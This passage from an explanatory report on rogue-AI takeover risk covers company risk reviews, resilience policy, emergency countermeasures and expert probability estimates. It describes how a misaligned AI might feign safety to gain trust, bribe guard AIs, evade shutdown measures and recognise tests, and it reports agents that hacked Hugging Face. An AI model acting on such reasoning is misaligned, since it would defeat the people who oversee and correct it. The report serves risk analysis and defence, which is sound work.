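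That month METR also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from AI that automates research, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI speeds up AI research, defenders have less time to prepare for each new generation of models.

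METR separately reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, but with much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing from the review.

### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the companies and said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick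 us successfully".

Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back, even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

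Anthropic's point about internal models holds for the takeover argument. A model that only employees use has fewer chances to influence the public, but it may work on the developer's most valuable code and computers, where a rogue deployment could start.

The report is weaker evidence than METR's assessment in that its sources were anonymous and gave no test results that outsiders could check. But they knew about models that METR's spring assessment could not have covered, so their account is a good reason not to assume that METR's reassuring finding about robustness still holds for the strongest unreleased models. It does not show that one of those models could survive a serious attempt to shut it down.

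### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people keeping control. They argue that organisations are slow to use new technology where mistakes are dangerous, and that an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it serious power. An AI that misunderstood instructions or ignored common sense would usually fail at that stage.

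Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want many of the defences to be outside the AI. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment without knowing what the sender wants. They oppose relying on a few trusted companies to control the most powerful AI, partly because a single failure at one of them could be disastrous.

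This approach has an advantage over trying to make every model safe, because its defences also work against a criminal who uses an obedient AI. Countries can justify paying for them even if they doubt that AIs will ever seek power. Jackson (2026) of RAND argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did in July. A software company can have a model search its code for flaws before releasing it. This helps most when attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side's AI can find 90 of them, and the company fixes all the flaws it finds before release. If both find the same 90, the attacker finds none of the remaining ten. If each side's chance of finding a flaw is independent of the other's, the attacker finds about nine of the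 ten, and may need only one.

The main weakness of resilience is that defences are uneven. An AI could use weakly defended organisations, such as many schools and water companies, to steal money or cause disruption. But it could run few copies of itself there, because these organisations rarely own many specialised chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsafe systems fail in minor roles, so they don't get more important ones. This argument holds for systems that are careless or don't understand what people want. But an AI that understood what people want, and was waiting for a better chance to pursue its own goals, would pass the same tests and get the more important job. Slow adoption would still give people longer to discover those goals, and would limit what the AI could do in the meantime.

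### Failed attempts as warnings

If misaligned AIs make clumsy attempts to gain power before a competent one, people can learn from them. A visible failure can expose a weak defence and persuade governments to act. The incidents of 2026 partly test this, although none of the agents involved is known to have sought lasting power.

The Hugging Face break-in got attention. On 29 September, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The next day, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that AI companies should pay for damage their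 systems cause.

People still disagreed about what the warning meant. The senators were split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the main lesson was about self-serving hype, which was steering regulators towards the wrong solutions. Moody objected to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and hides other problems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought a federal AI safety law might be a remote possibility before the November election.

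METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Without those facts, each side can interpret the same incident to fit what it already believes. A warning is most useful when people agree beforehand on how they will respond, such as by pausing a type of test after any escape.

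Warnings may also come too late. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky expects some signs of an AI takeover but compares it to a revolution, in which people may put up with a government for years, then turn on it within days once they see that others will join them. A government that watched only for open fighting would have little time to respond. The comparison fits best when many AIs already run much of the economy, since a single AI trying to make its first thousand copies can't rely on others to rise up with it.

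### Would AIs guard people against other AIs?

Many companies and governments have capable AIs, so an AI that tried to take over would face others that could detect and oppose it. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a single AI overpowers the world, but a much weaker one if the AIs share goals that people don't. Karnofsky argues that the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of people.

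An AI guard with misaligned goals wouldn't necessarily join a plot. Suppose another AI has a 30 percent chance of taking over and offers the guard a tenth of what it gains. If the guard values a complete takeover at 1, the offer is worth at most 0.03. If doing its job honestly is worth more than that to the guard, it does better by reporting the plot. The guard would also have to trust the plotter to share power afterwards, when nobody could enforce the promise. A reward for reporting would make the plot even less attractive.

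A bargain like this is most likely to work with a guard that wants vast resources and gets almost none of them from honest work. Copies of the same model may not need a bargain, because they could already have the same goal.

Using several AIs as guards helps only if they don't all miss the same plots. Suppose five AIs check for plots, and each has a 20 percent chance of letting one pass. If their decisions are independent, a plot gets past all five in about one in 3,000 attempts. If all five are copies of one model and always decide alike, a plot gets past them in one in five attempts. Models from different companies should be less alike than copies, but they may share some flaws because companies train them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

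The Hugging Face incident suggests that people shouldn't expect AIs to report each other without being asked. METR's investigators found only three to six examples in the agents' records of agents briefly considering alerting people to the hacking, according to Platformer. But OpenAI had given these agents a test to pass and had not assigned any of them to monitor the others. An AI trained and rewarded for reporting misconduct might behave very differently.

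### Emergency options

If all of this fails, people could face an AI that has already spread around the world. Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examined three ways the United States might respond at short notice without other countries' help.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then the attack might not work, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and the buildings that house large computing facilities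 may offer similar protection. The attack could therefore wreck the power grid while leaving many of the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a war and fire back.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but there is no single switch for it. One option Vermeer considered is disrupting the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. The directory depends on root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If those servers were disrupted, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could keep its own list of addresses and carry on. Another option is to stop the largest network companies from directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States.

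Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some.

None of these measures would remove any copies. In the growth model, an internet shutdown lowers *g* because it makes spreading harder, but it could also lower *d* because people would have to organise the removal without the internet. People would also lose services that payments, emergency workers and factories rely on. A shutdown would make most sense if people already had another way to find and remove the copies.

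Vermeer also considered using specialised AI against the rogue one. One kind of program would spread widely and use up computing power that the rogue AI needed, and another would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The search program could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power wherever it could. But tight human control might restrict the search program too much for it to win, and loosening that control enough might let it escape as well. Vermeer thought AI tools were somewhat more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

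Vermeer deliberately studied an extreme case, in which the rogue AI had spread worldwide or soon would, and might be able to survive without human maintainers. If people knew where the AI was running, cutting the power to those data centres would usually be better than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown. If it still needed people to maintain its machines, they could also refuse. People lose these milder options as an AI spreads and becomes self-sufficient, leaving only those that are most damaging and least likely to work.

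Vermeer concluded that prevention matters most. He also concluded that governments should agree on a joint response before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably not enough. Participants in RAND's exercises also wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They indicated that the United States had neither such a plan nor the capabilities to carry it out.

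## How likely experts think it is, and what the estimates rest on

In 2021 Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk of a rogue AI, by giving a probability to each of his six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that the whole argument holds. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

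| Premise, for the years to 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful planning systems | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
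| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his exact result. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah chose figures without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, later adjusted to about 4. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), thought 5 percent was much too low.

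Events since 2021 have removed much of the doubt about Carlsmith's first two premises. Carlsmith allowed that collections of specialised programs might do most of the work, leaving little reason to build systems that plan. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the best of these can break into hardened networks without help. If we treat both premises as certain and keep his other figures, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5.1 to 9.9 percent.

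### The two premises about gaining power

The conditional question assumes that people have deployed an AI with misaligned goals, so the answer depends mainly on the premises about trillion-dollar damage and permanent loss of power. Multiplying the probabilities of these two premises gives 26 percent for Carlsmith and about 1 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about everything up to deployment, but they put the probability of both later outcomes about 20 times lower.

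Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that deployed systems would seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. If unsafe systems are useful and easier to build than safe ones, he expects the least responsible companies to use them and others to follow to avoid falling behind. Peter Slattery, who helped run a study of expert opinion on AI catastrophes, similarly argued in a University of Queensland news release (2026) that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down.

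The remaining 35 percent mainly reflects the possibility that people would respond to earlier, smaller failures. Companies would have strong reasons to prevent such expensive mistakes, and the systems' goals might be too short-term, or their abilities too limited, to cause so much damage. No known AI incident has come close to the threshold. Amodei estimates that even the internet takeover he warned about would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

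Carlsmith gave only a 40 percent chance that damage on this scale would grow into a permanent loss of human power, because even $1 trillion in damage falls far short of that outcome. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, yet the country still had a working government. The first *International AI Safety Report* notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. However, neither kind of virus can plan how to defeat the people fighting it, as a capable AI might.

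After a trillion-dollar disaster, people might also take steps that were politically impossible before, such as banning some kinds of AI worldwide. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power, and that people have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. But if safer AI costs more or works less well, people who insist on it will be at a disadvantage against those who don't. This would include people who use only safe AI to defend against unsafe AI.

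The 26 percent figure only roughly answers how likely an unsafe system is to take over once deployed. It assumes that unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones, not that anyone has deployed one, so it should be higher if someone has. But it also covers every system people deploy until 2070, including any connected to weapons or factories. If there were 20 systems (an invented number) with equal and independent chances of taking over, each would need only about a 1.5 percent chance for the total to reach 26 percent.

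Changing the two premises has a large effect on the result:

| Trillion-dollar damage | Growth into permanent loss of power | Both, given the first three premises | All six premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 40% | 26% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 40% | 38% | 7.5% |
| 65% | 5% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 65% | 90% | 59% | 11.6% |
| 25% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 16.9% |

The premise about permanent loss of power affects Carlsmith's result more than the premise about trillion-dollar damage. Using the superforecasters' figure for the first reduces his result to an eighth, while using their figure for the second reduces it to a little less than half. Carlsmith became somewhat less confident after reading the superforecasters' written arguments, but they didn't change his mind much. He was also unsure how far to trust forecasters on questions about the distant future, where they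 have less of a track record.

### Many conditions or many routes

In an early online discussion, one critic also used a list of conditions, arguing that an AI could not easily take over the internet because nine things would all have to be true. The AI would have to hide its actions from its makers. The computers it hijacked would have to suit its work, and it would have to be able to split that work among them. It would have to gain enough to justify the risk of discovery, without noticeably slowing the machines down, and use what it gained to take over more computers. It would also have to become an expert in computer security, break through defences without arousing suspicion, and adapt its software to many kinds of machine.

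If the nine conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all nine hold would be about 13 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 1 in 512. Another participant replied that several conditions were easy to meet, since ordinary malware already hid itself and a criminal botnet was already using other people's computers to mine Bitcoin. The condition about expertise in computer security has also become much easier to meet since then. A condition known to be true no longer lowers the combined probability.

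Kaj Sotala made the opposite argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). An AI might escape from its developer, or people might release it for profit or because they felt it deserved freedom. A single AI might gain power quickly, or many AIs might gain it gradually. Either could use cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulation. If any one of these routes would be enough, people have to block all of them, and showing that one is unlikely to work does little to lower the estimate of the total risk.

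Both arguments depend on how much the steps, or the routes, tend to succeed or fail together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a takeover needs all of six steps to succeed, each with a 70 percent chance. Or suppose it needs only one of five routes to succeed, each with a 10 percent chance.

| How the chances are related | All six steps succeed | At least one of five routes succeeds |
|---|---|---|
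| Independent | 12% | 41% |
| Partly linked | 37% | 23% |
| Completely linked | 70% | 10% |

In the partly linked case, an unknown factor, such as the quality of the world's defences, affects every chance at once. For the six steps, defences are equally likely to be weak, which gives each step a 95 percent chance, or strong, which gives each a 45 percent chance. For the five routes, there is a 20 percent chance that defences are weak, which gives each route a 46 percent chance. Otherwise, each route has a 1 percent chance.

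If a takeover needs many steps, and those steps tend to succeed or fail together, it is more likely than it would be if the steps were independent. A critic who treats them as independent will therefore underestimate the risk. If a takeover could use any of several routes, and those routes tend to succeed or fail together, treating them as independent will overestimate the risk. For example, five plans that all rely on fooling the same security team are not much more likely to succeed than one.

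Carlsmith's method accounts for these links in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the partly linked example, the first step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding. But if the first five steps succeed, defences are almost certainly weak, and the sixth has a 94 percent chance. Someone who used 70 percent for every step would put the chance of all six succeeding at 12 percent instead of 37.

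People find this adjustment hard to make. Carlsmith also worried that people avoid giving very high probabilities, so each extra premise lowers the result. The superforecasters' probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when they directly estimated the chance that all six are true. The difference doesn't show which estimate is better, because a direct guess can overlook conditions that a list would reveal. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

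Success at one step can also make the next less likely. An AI that steals a lot of money can buy more computers, but the theft also gives the police a reason to look for it. When that happens, multiplying the separate chances of each step overestimates the risk.

Most takeover stories have several steps that all have to succeed and several ways to achieve each. For example, an AI could get money by working, committing fraud or stealing, but it would also need somewhere to run. If six independent steps each had one route with a 50 percent chance of working, all six would succeed about 1.6 percent of the time. Adding a second independent route with the same chance to each step would raise that to about 18 percent.

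The estimates also depend on which probabilities are multiplied. One reviewer of Carlsmith's argument thought that asking what must go wrong gives lower estimates of the risk than asking what people must achieve to be safe. For example, if people have to stop ten independent takeover attempts and have a 95 percent chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent.

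### What the surveys asked

Most published estimates are single figures, not products of several probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version of the question asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause this. The answers date from October 2023. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

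More recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June. The institute asked about catastrophes in which AI directly kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It requested one estimate assuming AI remains a capable assistant, and another assuming AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk also estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause.

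| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
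| 59 attendees at a meeting on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

Only the question about inability to control AI comes close to asking about a takeover, and it doesn't assume the AI has misaligned goals. Suppose a researcher thinks a catastrophe of this kind is 10 percent likely, and can happen only if somebody deploys a capable AI with misaligned goals. The researcher should then put the risk after such a deployment at 25 percent if they think the deployment is 40 percent likely, but at only 12.5 percent if they think it is 80 percent likely. The surveys didn't ask how likely such a deployment is, so we can't work out how high most researchers think the risk would be after one.

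The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. Their median estimate for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI was twice their median for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as likely. The wording probably made researchers think of a danger that the general question hadn't brought to mind. In a 2023 survey about human extinction, asking for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage made the median about 750,000 times lower. Such a large effect suggests that many people have no stable estimate of a very unlikely event.

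The 2026 questions about mass death don't directly measure the chance of a takeover, because they include deaths from terrorists or armies using obedient AI and leave out a takeover that most people survive. The experts also gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and mistakes in critical infrastructure. They gave a 5 percent chance, even if progress was rapid, that a catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by the same date. Like the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises, they think serious damage is much more likely than a global catastrophe.

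The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard University event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 percent beforehand, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers. People who think a danger is unlikely are less likely to attend an event about it or make a career of preventing it. Surveying AI researchers in general reduces this problem, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Critics also object that asking researchers for a probability implies they have special knowledge of the future.

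In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported 241 AI models' answers to the general question of how large that risk is. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers are weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from human writing, including articles about earlier surveys.

### Why experts disagree

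Estimates by well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on such lists are not all estimating the same thing. The 46 percent listed for Christiano was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

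Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. Experts can therefore agree on every test result from today's models and still disagree about the risk. According to the first edition, researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms, so each expert has to fill in the details.

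For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to find the main points on which they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Long discussions barely changed either group's estimate. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms from AI, the worried group's estimate was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

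One of the most useful short-term questions they found was whether, before 2030, an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. METR's finding about rogue deployments in spring 2026 was between yes and no.

### Grading the evidence instead

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies rather than estimating probabilities. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and had results that would carry over to real use. A serious failure on any of these made the evidence "speculative". Evidence with mostly middling scores was "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if it counted against the property. Evidence needed mostly good scores to be "highly" plausible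 or implausible.

A grade of "weakly plausible" could fit a risk of 1 percent or 50 percent, just as an uninspected bridge may be sound or close to collapse. Uuk and colleagues also didn't combine their eight grades into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

The evidence was strongest for strategic deception. Of the seven studies assessed, four gave weak support, two were speculative and one gave weak evidence against it. Stricter judges would have rated the evidence for six of the eight properties as speculative, while more generous judges would have rated the evidence for strategic deception and agency (the ability to pursue goals independently) as highly plausible.

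Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, so they probably included more striking results than a random selection would have. The evidence was still graded as only weak, so a different selection would probably not have made it look stronger at the time.

Their search for studies ended in August 2025, and some of the grades are now out of date. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, as weakly implausible. By the autumn of 2026, newer Claude models were often recognising the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which makes it harder for newer studies to get a better grade.
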